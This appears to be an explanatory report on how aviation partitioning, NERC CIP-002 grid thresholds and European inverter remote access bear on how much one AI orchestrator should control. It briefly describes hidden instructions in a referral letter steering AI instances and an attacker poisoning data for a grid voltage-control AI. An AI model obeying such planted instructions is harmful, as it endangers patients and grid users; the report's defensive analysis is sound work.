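1. **Memory.** The system integrator decides in advance which memory addresses each partition may use. A circuit in the processor checks every access. If the fuel program tries to write to the displays' memory, the circuit blocks it and reports a fault.
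2. **Time.** Each partition runs in fixed slots. A hardware timer ends the slot whether or not the program has finished.
3. **Input and output.** A partition can send and receive only through channels that the integrator has configured. A fuel program with no channel to the brakes can't send them a command.
4. **Fault containment.** When a fault occurs, a health monitor takes a preset action, such as restarting one partition while the others keep running.

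A core program called the kernel enforces these limits, so it must be at least as trustworthy as the most critical program it hosts. Rushby describes a design that keeps the kernel minimal and puts most operating-system services inside the individual partitions, so that less code could break the protection.

Partitioning only keeps functions on a shared computer from interfering with one another. If the processor burns out, every partition on it stops, so aircraft still need duplicate hardware.

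Partitioning also lets engineers match their effort to the importance of each program. Without it, a self-test routine inside the autopilot would have to meet the same standard as the autopilot, because a bug in the routine could corrupt the rest. Rushby points out that this requirement discourages suppliers from adding software that might improve safety.

### An overrun in an ARINC 653 schedule

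ARINC 653 is an industry standard for the interface between avionics programs and the operating system. It organises processor time into a major frame, a timetable that repeats for as long as the computer runs. Here is an invented 50-millisecond frame:

| Partition | Slot (ms) | Processor time it normally needs (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Displays | 0–15 | 12 |
| Flight management | 15–30 | 13 |
| Fuel | 30–40 | 9 |
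| Maintenance | 40–45 | 4 |
| Unused | 45–50 | – |

Suppose a flight management calculation needs an unusually long 22 ms. At 30 ms, the timer interrupts it with 7 ms of work left. The kernel saves its state and starts the fuel program on time. Maintenance also keeps its slot, and the displays start the next frame at 50 ms as usual. Flight management resumes at 65 ms and finishes the calculation at 72 ms, 42 ms after its original slot ended. It then has only 8 ms for a new calculation that normally takes 13 ms, so it will fall behind again unless its designers let it skip a calculation.

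If flight management were stuck in an endless loop, it would use up its own 15 ms in every frame until the health monitor restarted it. The other three programs would still get their time.

The displays might not get their data, however. If they show a route that flight management calculates, that route is now out of date. ARINC 653 has a type of channel that marks a message as invalid once it passes a set age, so the displays can remove the route from the screen. Partitioning keeps the display program running, but the program's designers still have to decide what it does without good input.

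### What robust partitioning requires

DO-297, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2005, is the main guidance for integrated modular avionics. It describes robust partitioning as isolation equivalent to that of separate computers, even when a hosted program contains design errors. The partitioning must have three properties:

- It adequately separates the functions that share the platform's resources.
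- It doesn't rely on any required behaviour of the hosted programs.
- The system can determine during operation, with suitable confidence, that the partitioning is working.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, adds more specific conditions. A partition must not contaminate another's code, data, inputs or outputs, and it may use the processor only during its scheduled time. If hardware used by only one partition fails, the failure must not harm the others. The software that enforces the partitions must meet the highest assurance level required of any program it separates.

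The condition that protection can't depend on a program's own behaviour also applies well to AI. A hospital could meet it with a permission check, outside the model, that stops its orchestrator from switching off the generators. Telling the orchestrator never to switch them off would not meet the condition, because that protection would depend on the orchestrator obeying.

Sharing a computer also shifts work to whoever integrates the system. Krodel and Romanski (2008) explain in *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* that integration used to mean little more than loading a program onto its own computer. With IMA, the suppliers of the hardware, operating system and applications have to share their requirements and assumptions, and someone has to trace and verify them. A hospital that connects one model to equipment from four suppliers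 has to do the same work, probably with fewer engineers.

Multicore processors make robust partitioning harder to demonstrate. They run several programs at once on separate cores, but the cores usually share memory and the paths to it. Suppose engineers move the maintenance program to a second core, where it reads large amounts of memory during the fuel program's slot. If waiting for memory slows the fuel program by 30%, it needs 11.7 ms instead of 9 and misses its deadline, even though no program has overrun its slot or accessed another's memory.

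Engineers call such shared paths interference channels. In guidance documents both numbered 20-193, the FAA and its European counterpart expect applicants to identify these channels and verify their means of controlling them. If a manufacturer can show that activity on one core cannot take time or resources from programs on another, suppliers may verify their programs separately. This evidence is hard to get because the delay depends on what all the cores are doing, and chipmakers don't always disclose how their shared circuits work.

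### No single failure may be catastrophic

The US regulation on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable and, separately, that no single failure cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) explains one way to comply. Manufacturers may show compliance by other methods, but the regulation is binding.

The FAA grades failure conditions by their effect. The table adds the software level that usually goes with each grade.

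| Grade | Effect | Allowed probability per flight hour, on the order of | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

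The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They therefore allowed 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. Later they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, which left 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

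Even a component that easily meets that figure, failing only once in a trillion hours, must not be able to destroy the aircraft by itself, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Suppose that two cabinets each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour, and that losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. If 1% of failures come from a shared cause, such as loss of cooling, the probability of losing both is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. The shared cause would be unacceptable even if the probability met the target, because it counts as a single failure.

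This limits which functions engineers may host on the same computer, although the circular has no list of forbidden combinations. The manufacturer first considers what happens if each function fails or malfunctions, and then what happens if several do. The FAA warns that failures graded minor or major on their own can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Losing the main attitude display in cloud is survivable if the standby instrument works, but losing both could be catastrophic, so they can't depend on the same computer. The number of functions matters only through its effect on the consequences of failure, so a dozen may share a computer if losing or corrupting all of them would not be catastrophic. The circular also tells manufacturers to look, as process plants do, for common causes that could disable both a system and its safeguard.

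The probability targets apply to failures that engineers can control statistically, such as worn-out parts. For mistakes in requirements, design and code, the FAA relies on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. The FAA also considers it infeasible to estimate pilot error numerically. An AI model's bad decision is more like a design mistake or a pilot's error than a worn-out part. Testing could hardly establish a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour anyway, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

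This process depends on grading each hazard correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS could push the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had graded unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed pilots would respond quickly, so the ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply. False sensor readings triggered MCAS before two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Partitioning would not have helped, because the software did what its designers had specified. The 2024 circular implements part of the law that Congress passed after the crashes and puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times.

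### One model that commands several partitions

An AI orchestrator on an airliner might direct three programs that control engine thrust, fuel transfer and cabin pressure, with the orchestrator and each program in its own partition. If the orchestrator wrongly concluded during a climb that the aircraft was descending, it would reduce thrust, move fuel for landing and start to adjust the cabin to the pressure at the destination. All three commands would be wrong, but even partitioning that worked perfectly would not stop them, because each would arrive on time through an approved channel and no program would touch another's memory.

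Partitioning keeps faults from spreading between programs that make their own decisions. It stops them from affecting each other outside approved channels, but an orchestrator works through those channels. The hospital's firewalls have the same limitation.

The single-failure rule fits this case much better than partitioning does. Wrong commands that come from one decision are not independent, so they would count as a single failure. The manufacturer would have to show that even the worst combination of commands the orchestrator could send wouldn't be catastrophic. It would probably give each control program limits that the orchestrator can't change, such as a minimum thrust during a climb. The programs would have to apply those limits using information from a source other than the orchestrator. If the thrust program relied on the orchestrator to determine whether the aircraft was climbing,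 an orchestrator error could make it apply the wrong limit.

Checking the combinations could take a lot of work. Four domains with ten settings each have 40 individual settings but 10,000 combinations. Engineers can rule out many of these in groups, and hard limits on each domain reduce the number further. Still, the work grows quickly with the span of control, so operators have a practical reason to keep that span small even where no rule requires it.

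### Separate instances of the same model

An operator could instead run a separate instance of the model for each domain, with its own memory, inputs and permissions. In the hospital, that would contain some failures and leave others shared:

| Problem | One orchestrator for four domains | Four instances of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| The running model crashes | All four lose it | One domain loses it |
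| A referral letter contains hidden instructions | Could affect all four | Mainly affects beds, if the other instances never receive the text |
| An attacker steals an access token | Exposes all four | Exposes one |
| The weather feed is wrong | Could affect all four | Affects every domain that uses the feed |
| The model learned a mistake in training | Could affect all four | Could affect all four |
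| The supplier releases a faulty update | Affects all four | Affects all four, unless the hospital updates them at different times |

This is a real improvement, especially against attackers, and it costs less than buying four different models. But the instances still share weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), training data and a supplier. If they also share a cloud service, one outage stops all four.

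The 777's primary flight computers have a similar weakness. Each of the three contains three different types of processor, and Boeing used a different compiler (the program that turns source code into processor instructions) for each type. This protects against a flaw in one chip or compiler, but all the processors run programs compiled from the same source code, so a mistake in that code could affect them all. Boeing relied on development assurance to deal with such mistakes. Nobody can inspect a large model's weights line by line as they can source code, which makes a shared model harder to trust. Experiments could measure how often instances of the same model, or different models, make the same mistake.

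Separate instances can also work against each other, as an autopilot and autothrottle can. The cooling instance might reduce power to an area just as the bed instance fills it with patients. The two can exchange messages, but free text could carry hidden instructions. A fixed set of numerical fields, such as "patients expected in wing B", is safer and resembles the configured channels between aircraft partitions. A false number could still get through, but it would do less damage than a hidden instruction.

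### Aviation rules for machine learning

Regulators have so far kept machine learning away from the most critical functions. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the US and European approaches. The FAA works from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots. The function has software level D, the level for software whose failure would have minor effects, and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA plans to start with models that don't change after deployment.

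The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) classifies AI by its relationship with people. Level 1 AI assists them, level 2 AI can take decisions or actions under their oversight, and level 3 AI can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA's first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07 of 10 November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as technical guidance tied to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI for later.

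AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September the agency was still moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The draft also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

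The main technical standard is ARP6983 / ED-324, a joint draft by two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limit the first issue to models that train offline on labelled examples and don't learn in service. The first issue also excludes software levels A and B, where a failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. A general-purpose language model that plans its own actions would fit these limits poorly. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft.

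None of these public descriptions sets a limit on how many functions one model may serve. The draft standard's basic unit is the machine learning constituent, a bounded set of one or more models and their data processing that engineers assure as a whole. The slides explain how several models can form one constituent, but not how one model could belong to several. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a constituent as performing "a specific function", which suggests that the committee was considering narrower systems.

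The exclusion of levels A and B could still restrict a shared model indirectly. Suppose one model served three functions, and losing any one of them would be a major failure. Each function alone would normally need level C, which the draft standard allows. But if losing or corrupting all three together would be hazardous, the shared model would normally need level B, and the manufacturer couldn't use the standard for it.

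## Power plants: the 1,500-megawatt threshold

Aircraft manufacturers have to work out, for each design, how bad a combined failure would be. North America's rules for grid control systems mostly replace that analysis with fixed megawatt thresholds. If a control system can affect enough capacity to reach a threshold, its owner must meet stricter security requirements. Regulators have applied this kind of consequence threshold for about ten years.

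The thresholds are in CIP-002, one of the critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In the US, these standards become mandatory when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Grid companies use CIP-002 to rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact, based on the harm that losing or misusing each system could cause. Other CIP standards set the duties for each rating.

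Version 5.1a of CIP-002 is still in force. FERC approved version 8 on 19 March 2026 in its *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026). Version 8 takes effect on 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that monitor compliance for NERC. The megawatt thresholds are the same in both versions. Version 8 mainly changes the treatment of companies that own transmission lines.

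### What the thresholds measure

Criterion 2.1 of NERC's *CIP-002-8* applies to generating units at a single plant location with a combined capability of at least 1,500 MW. A control system that the units share is rated medium if it could, within 15 minutes, harm the reliable operation of units totaling at least 1,500 MW.

The criterion is based on the combined capacity of the affected units, which can differ from the output lost. A controller that could cut the output of four 500 MW units by 100 MW each would remove only 400 MW, but it would affect 2,000 MW of capacity. The controller's rating would depend on whether such a cut harms the units' reliable operation.

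NERC's drafters derived the 1,500 MW figure from the largest contingency reserves across regions. These reserves are spare capacity that can quickly replace a lost power plant, so the threshold roughly reflects how much the grid can lose at once and still recover. Other grids would need different thresholds, and one European estimate for remotely controlled solar power is 3 GW.

CIP-002 has separate thresholds for control centres and for automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to stop a wider collapse:

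| What the control system serves | Threshold | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units at one plant | 1,500 MW | Medium |
| A generator operator's control centre | 1,500 MW in one interconnection | Medium |
| A balancing authority's control centre | 1,500 MW in one interconnection | Medium |
| A balancing authority's control centre | 3,000 MW in one interconnection | High |
| Automatic load shedding under a common control system | 300 MW | Medium |

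(A balancing authority keeps supply and demand matched in its area. An interconnection is a large network whose generators all run in step.)

The 300 MW criterion applies only to load shedding that starts without a human operator, under a programme that reliability standards require. So NERC already treats automatic action as relevant to the rating, at least for this function. An AI service that switched off 300 MW of air conditioners to save its customers money would probably not meet the criterion, because it would not be part of such a programme.

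Megawatts are a poor measure for transmission control centres, so NERC uses points instead. A line at 200 to 299 kilovolts scores 700 points, and one at 300 to 499 kilovolts scores 1,300. A centre with more than 6,000 points normally gets a medium rating, so one with eight 230-kilovolt lines (5,600 points) would fall below the threshold and one with nine (6,300) would exceed it. According to FERC's order, NERC ran a field test of 22 organisations on both sides of the threshold and found no grid impact that would justify a medium rating for their control centres, so the threshold seems cautious. Regulators could build similar scores for hospitals or large buildings, where no single unit measures the harm a failure would cause.

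### Fifteen minutes

The time limit comes from NERC's definition of a BES Cyber Asset, the basic unit that CIP-002 sorts. (BES stands for bulk electric system, which generally means equipment at 100 kilovolts and above.) FERC's staff report *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) defines such an asset as a programmable device whose loss, degradation or misuse would harm grid equipment within 15 minutes of the device acting wrongly or failing to act. Owners may not lower the rating by pointing to redundant equipment.

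This definition covers an AI that opens breakers or changes a generator's output in real time, but it fits slower systems less well. Suppose an AI plans tomorrow's output for 20 power plants and wrongly schedules half of them to stay off during the evening peak. The harm comes many hours after the mistake, so the planning system may fall outside the definition even if nobody checks the schedule. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an attacker alters market bids, causing a grid operator to dispatch the wrong units, and the imbalance leads to rolling blackouts.

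### Duties above the threshold

CIP-002 doesn't limit the size of a shared control system. NERC says the standard's criteria "do not constitute stand-alone compliance requirements". A company could put 10,000 MW under one control system if it met the duties that come with that system's rating.

Owners of medium- and high-impact systems must assess the background of people with access, require multi-factor authentication for remote logins and protect the equipment physically. They must also keep a record of the approved software configuration and assess vulnerabilities at least every 15 months. Low-impact systems have far fewer requirements.

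Each new version of an AI orchestrator's model would presumably change the approved configuration. The owner would then have to verify, where possible, that the software came from the real supplier and that nobody had altered it. These checks would stop a counterfeit model, but a genuine one could pass them and still make bad decisions. The rating reflects harm from misoperation, whatever its cause, while most of the duties concern unauthorised access and changes. A high rating is therefore weak evidence that an orchestrator makes safe choices.

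### Splitting a four-unit plant

If a single control system runs all four 500 MW units at a gas-fired plant, it can shut down 2,000 MW within seconds, so it gets a medium rating. If the owner replaces it with two systems, one for Units 1 and 2 and another for Units 3 and 4, each can affect only 1,000 MW and both can get a low rating. Putting three units on one system and the fourth on another would leave the first system with a medium rating, because three units reach exactly 1,500 MW.

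However, the four units also depend on equipment that serves the whole plant. The owner has to check each controller of that equipment:

| Shared equipment | How its controller could stop all four units | What a split would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply | It closes the main gas valve | A separate valve and controller for each pair |
| Cooling water | It stops the pumps, and the turbines trip as their condensers warm up | Separate pumps and pump controls |
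| Instrument air (compressed air that moves valves) | It lets the pressure fall, and valves move to their default positions | Separate compressors and controls |
| Switchyard | It opens the breakers that connect the units to the grid | Separate breaker controls |

The 15-minute test affects the answer. A coal plant may hold several hours of fuel in bunkers beside its boilers, so staff would have time to respond if a conveyor controller failed, but a gas plant has no such buffer.

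CIP-002 rates programmable controllers, so the two pairs of units may share a pipe or an air tank. This is a problem only if one controller could cut off both pairs through the shared equipment. Even then, the owner can keep that controller shared and accept a medium rating for it alone, while the unit controls get low ratings.

Dividing the computer network doesn't necessarily separate the controllers, because they may also be connected by wires that bypass the network and its firewalls. Many plants send measurements over a pair of wires as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. Suppose 4 milliamps represents an air pressure of zero and 20 represents 10 bar, so a normal pressure of 7 bar gives 15.2 milliamps. Suppose also that, years ago, an electrician connected the pressure sensor to the nearest controller, which belongs to Unit 1, and ran another wire from there to the controller for Units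 3 and 4. If Unit 1's controller fails and sends 4 milliamps, the other controller may register a loss of air pressure and shut its units down.

Unit 1's controller could then affect all four units, so the split would have failed. To find such connections, engineers have to trace the wiring between controllers and read the control logic at both ends. They then have to reroute cables and rewrite any logic that depends on the other pair.

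### Is a split worth it?

One argument against splitting is its cost. Security compliance is expensive, but its requirements are written down, so an owner can budget for them. The search for hidden dependencies has no defined end, and it requires knowledge of fuel systems and vibration monitors as well as computers. A plant-wide control system also lets engineers use any signal anywhere in the control logic, which is one of its main attractions. After a split, even a useful signal from the other pair is a dependency that somebody has to justify.

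The saving can also be small. If the cooling water controller stays shared and keeps a medium rating, the owner still has to do much of the same training, monitoring and audit work for that one system. Splitting makes more sense in an old plant with few digital controls, or where the owner is about to replace the control system and can design the separation from the start.

There is no good public evidence on how many owners have split their plants or how well the splits have worked. FERC's audits are confidential, and its staff publish only anonymous lessons. In the 2024 lessons, staff told companies to evaluate logically segmented control centres at one site as a single centre. In 2025, they objected when companies ran small generators and large plants from the same room with the same personnel but left the small ones out of the total. The auditors thus considered the people using the computers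 as well as the computers themselves. By the same reasoning, two control systems controlled by one AI shouldn't count as separate.

A split can even make the worst outcome more likely, because the two halves may each have weaker security than the original. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of breaking into a medium-impact system and a 5% chance for each low-impact one. The undivided plant then has a 1% chance of losing all four units. With two truly independent halves, the chance of losing both is

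0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

But if both halves use the same software and maintenance contractor, an attacker who gets into one might have a 50% chance of getting into the other. The chance of losing all four units is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, up from 1% before the split. The split increases this risk whenever the chance of getting from one half into the other is above 20%. The chance of losing at least one pair is much higher than 1% whether or not the halves share software and a contractor. These numbers are invented. An owner could keep the stronger security on both halves, but CIP-002 would no longer require it.

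An owner could also undo a split by letting one AI orchestrator adjust all four units, because the orchestrator would be a shared system that can affect 2,000 MW within 15 minutes. Running two instances of the model on separate computers, one for each pair of units, would probably avoid the medium rating. Version 8 refers to each "discrete shared" system, and neither instance could affect more than 1,000 MW. But the criterion doesn't account for the possibility that both instances make the same mistake at the same moment.

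### One AI service, many small plants

Suppose ten companies each own two 100 MW solar farms in the same interconnection, and all ten hire one AI service to control the farms' output. The service controls 2,000 MW, as much as the four-unit plant produces. Criterion 2.1 doesn't apply, because it covers a single plant location and no location has more than 100 MW.

The control-centre criteria come closer. Criterion 2.11 covers a centre that performs a generator operator's reliability tasks for at least 1,500 MW in one interconnection, wherever the plants are. FERC staff say the total must include plants on local distribution networks, even those too small to count as part of the bulk electric system. Auditors found companies operating more than 500 such plants, with a combined capability of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes (roughly comparable to megawatts). An operator therefore can't avoid the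 threshold by spreading capacity across hundreds of sites if it runs them all from one control centre.

But the criterion adds up the capacity of one generator operator, a role for which companies register with NERC. The same AI service could fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how the companies arrange their contracts:

| Arrangement | Capacity that counts together | Likely result |
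|---|---|---|
| One company is the operator of all 20 farms and runs them from its control centre | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| Each of the ten owners remains the operator of its own farms and hires the AI service as a contractor | 200 MW per owner | Low |
| One company operates all 20 farms, but 10 are in the Eastern Interconnection and 10 in the Western | 1,000 MW in each | Low |
| The AI runs on a supplier's servers and no operating staff work there | Unclear | Depends on whether the servers belong to a control centre |

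Counting each interconnection separately makes physical sense, since a sudden loss of power in the Eastern Interconnection has little effect on frequency in the Western Interconnection. It's harder to defend rating the 20 farms differently when they have ten owners instead of one, since the grid would lose the same 2,000 MW if the AI disconnected them all.

Owners stay responsible for work they contract out. FERC staff describe companies that hired others to review firewall rules or test door-access systems and then failed to notice that nobody had done the work. But each solar owner is responsible only for its own 200 MW, and no criterion combines the ten owners' farms on the grounds that they all depend on the same service.

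It is unclear whether the last arrangement counts as a control centre, which NERC defines as one or more facilities that host operating personnel, together with the associated data centres. If an AI takes over the work and a company closes its control room, there may be no operating personnel. An auditor could argue that the people who supervise the AI are operating personnel wherever they sit, which seems the more sensible reading. The revised definition that FERC approved in March was about transmission owners, and FERC's order doesn't discuss automated operation.

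NERC is aware of the wider gap. In its roadmap, it finds that most of the operational technology that runs the grid now falls outside the medium- and high-impact rules, and that attackers could "aggregate small compromises into large-scale effects". Nearly all new generation may allow remote access, including by companies that aren't registered with NERC. In one of the roadmap's hypothetical scenarios, an attacker overwhelms a widely used cloud interface for small generators and knocks 1,500 MW of solar power offline. That equals the threshold for a single plant, but the loss is spread across many small generators.

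So far, regulators have mainly responded by improving security at each small site. FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, a standard with stronger protections for low-impact systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2029. NERC notes that the new requirements suggest multi-factor authentication but do not make it mandatory. Stronger logins would make a coordinated attack on the solar farms harder, but they would not stop a mistaken command from the AI service, because the service has a valid login for every farm.

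A rule for AI orchestrators could close this gap if it counted all the capacity that one service can control, whoever owns the plants. Regulators would need to know which plants each service controls, and probably to register the service itself. They would also have to decide whether two services built on the same model count as one.

### A practical barrier to cloud-hosted AI

The duties that follow from a medium rating can come close to a ban on cloud-based AI, although CIP-002 itself forbids nothing. FERC staff explain that the current CIP standards predate cloud services and don't provide for them. A grid company may be unable to run background checks on a cloud provider's employees, and the provider may refuse to reveal its system configuration or allow an active vulnerability test. The staff conclude that companies using the cloud for higher-impact systems are currently unlikely to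 be able to show that they comply.

Suppose one registered operator uses a cloud-hosted AI to run fourteen 100 MW farms, totaling 1,400 MW. The system has a low rating, and cloud hosting is workable. Adding a fifteenth farm brings the total to 1,500 MW and raises the rating to medium, and the company may then have no way to show that the same service complies. FERC staff report that companies have already found themselves in this position after adding assets. The threshold therefore acts much like a cap on cloud-hosted control, although NERC didn't design it as one.

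The barrier may not last. WECC's *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-party Cloud Services* describes how NERC's drafting team first tried to fit cloud services into the existing standards. In August 2025 the team decided this was too difficult and began developing a separate series. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) calls the proposed "100-series" a parallel and more flexible model. If NERC adopts it, cloud-hosted AI could become practical above 1,500 MW, and the security duties would discourage large spans of control less.

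### AI in grid control rooms

NERC's roadmap treats AI mainly as a target for attackers. In its hypothetical example, an attacker poisons the data used by an AI system that controls voltage without waiting for an operator. The system then makes several transformers switch back and forth between voltage settings, which destabilises the grid and leads to unplanned load shedding. The roadmap's recommendations include more work on cloud services and continued monitoring of companies that aggregate small generators, but no specific rule for AI control.

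In July 2025, while preparing the roadmap, NERC asked grid companies to rank 34 security risks. One was attacks on AI tools, but none covered mistakes an AI might make without being attacked.

FERC staff's three lessons from the 2025 audits concern small generators, contractors and cloud services. An AI service for many solar farms could raise all three issues, though none of the lessons is about AI.

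Grid operators and the US government have mostly described AI as a tool for people in the control room. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, discusses machine learning that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations to help them decide faster. In *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, Larson (2026) reports that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. With this kind of support, the operator still approves each action, but managing operations could eventually include direct control.

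Advisory tools may already count as BES Cyber Assets under CIP-002. NERC's definition depends on whether misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes, and it has no exception for systems that act through a person. If operators routinely follow a tool's recommendations within a few minutes, a wrong recommendation could meet that test. An owner who wanted to exclude the tool would have to show that operators check its advice well enough to catch a dangerous error in time.

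## Solar inverters: remote control by manufacturers

CIP-002 adds up the capacity that one plant or one operator runs. But in European solar power, some of the companies that can control the most capacity neither own nor operate the plants. They make inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, and can send commands over the internet to equipment on a very large number of roofs.

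### From the cloud to the roof

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current used by the grid, and matches its output to the grid's voltage and frequency. Under the European standards for inverters, EN 50549, it must disconnect if the frequency leaves the range of 47.5 to 51.5 Hz, or if the voltage stays outside 85% to 110% of its normal value for too long. Installers and manufacturers can change settings such as these limits on site or remotely.

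*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed public account of who can control solar inverters remotely. SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's trade association, commissioned the study from DNV, a risk and certification company, and the association's board adopted it.

On a typical house, control works like this:

1. The inverter connects through the home's router to the manufacturer's cloud service and uploads its readings.
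2. The owner's phone app and the installer's web portal work through the same cloud. The manufacturer decides what each of them may see or change.
3. The manufacturer can send commands, settings or new firmware (the inverter's built-in software) to one inverter or to its whole fleet.

Manufacturers use remote access to diagnose faults, fix security holes and add features, and some limit the warranty on inverters that stay offline. DNV assumed that 70% of small systems are online but thought the true share was above 90%. Large solar farms usually have their own control system, so the manufacturer has no direct access after commissioning, though it still supplies the firmware.

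If an average roof has 10 kW of panels, 300,000 roofs add up to 3,000 MW, twice the CIP-002 threshold for a single plant. A manufacturer could switch off all their inverters with one command, or send an update that switches them off on a certain date or under a certain grid condition.

A shared setting can be dangerous even if nobody sends a command. Until 2011, German rules required many small solar systems to disconnect when the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Each system worked as specified, but there were eventually so many that a slight rise in frequency could have switched off several gigawatts at once. Technicians had to change the settings on several hundred thousand systems.

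### Why rules for large plants miss this control

Rooftop systems made up about 65% of Europe's 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, puts most duties on the operators of critical infrastructure. Germany, for example, sets the threshold for these operators at 104 MW, about 10,000 times the size of a household system. Homeowners fall far below it, and the manufacturer isn't the operator of their systems. According to SolarPower Europe's study, large installers, manufacturers and service providers often have access to more capacity than such thresholds but are unlikely to count as operators.

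The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, will apply in full from December 2027. It covers inverters, but the 2025 rules put them in the default category, in which manufacturers assess their own compliance. Because the Act regulates products, it doesn't limit how many inverters one company can control.

Not everyone thinks the gap is large. PV Tech's *European solar cybersecurity needs superior implementation, says SolarPower Europe* quotes a speaker who described the existing EU rules as relatively comprehensive, with implementation still under way. The EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity lets a national authority give a company a stricter rating if one cyberattack could affect a whole group of companies at once and the group's combined impact is above the threshold. CIP-002 doesn't add up impact across owners in this way. However, the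 EU provision depends on the risk of a cyberattack, so it wouldn't clearly cover an honest mistake in an update.

### How DNV arrived at 3 GW

DNV listed ways in which someone could misuse remote access and scored each from 1 to 5 for its impact on the grid, how easy it would be and how likely it was. It then multiplied the three numbers. These are four of the nine scenarios it scored:

| Scenario | Impact | Ease | Likelihood | Score |
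|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers use an installer's or other third party's access | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Hackers use a manufacturer's access | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Hackers put malicious code into a manufacturer's firmware | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| A manufacturer cooperates with attackers and gives them direct control | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25 |

A score of 25 to 39 counts as high risk and 40 or more as critical. None of the nine scores exceeds 36, but SolarPower Europe's *New report* (2025), the press release for the study, lists three of 14 risk areas as critical, counting rooftop and large systems separately. The ratings are therefore best read as a rough ranking. They cover only deliberate acts, and DNV did not estimate how often a manufacturer might disrupt the grid by accident.

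On the impact scale, 3 GW is the reserve the European grid needs to keep available, and 10 GW is the loss that DNV estimates would most likely cause cascading outages. DNV says the 10 GW figure needs more research.

DNV also used the European grid operators' planning model for 2030 to simulate whether a sudden change in solar output in one region would overload lines or push voltages out of range. It used a second model to test how far the grid's frequency would fall if gigawatts of solar power disappeared. DNV concluded that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have significant implications for Europe's grid.

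DNV's published results show a grid quite resilient to sudden losses of generation, so simple shutdowns are less worrying than this conclusion suggests. When two French nuclear units tripped together in 2023 and removed 2.66 GW, the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the level at which the grid automatically disconnects customers.

DNV was more worried about voltage. Inverters can supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy but raises or lowers the voltage. If an attacker repeatedly switched a large fleet between supplying and absorbing it, the voltage could swing fast enough to make protective devices disconnect other power plants. DNV could not say how far automatic voltage controls would counteract this. The detailed assumptions and results are in a confidential appendix, so outsiders can't check how much inverter capacity an attacker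 would need to cause a cascade of disconnections.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the day before the study came out, suggests that no single number of gigawatts separates a safe loss from a dangerous one. Groothuis (2025), a member of the European Parliament, wrote in a parliamentary question, *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, that Spain's grid collapsed after a drop of 2.2 GW. France lost more than that in 2023 with little effect. Investigators attributed the blackout to a cascade of excessive voltages, which supports DNV's concern about voltage. They found no sign of a cyberattack, so the blackout is not evidence of how likely an attack on inverters is.

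### How much each manufacturer can reach

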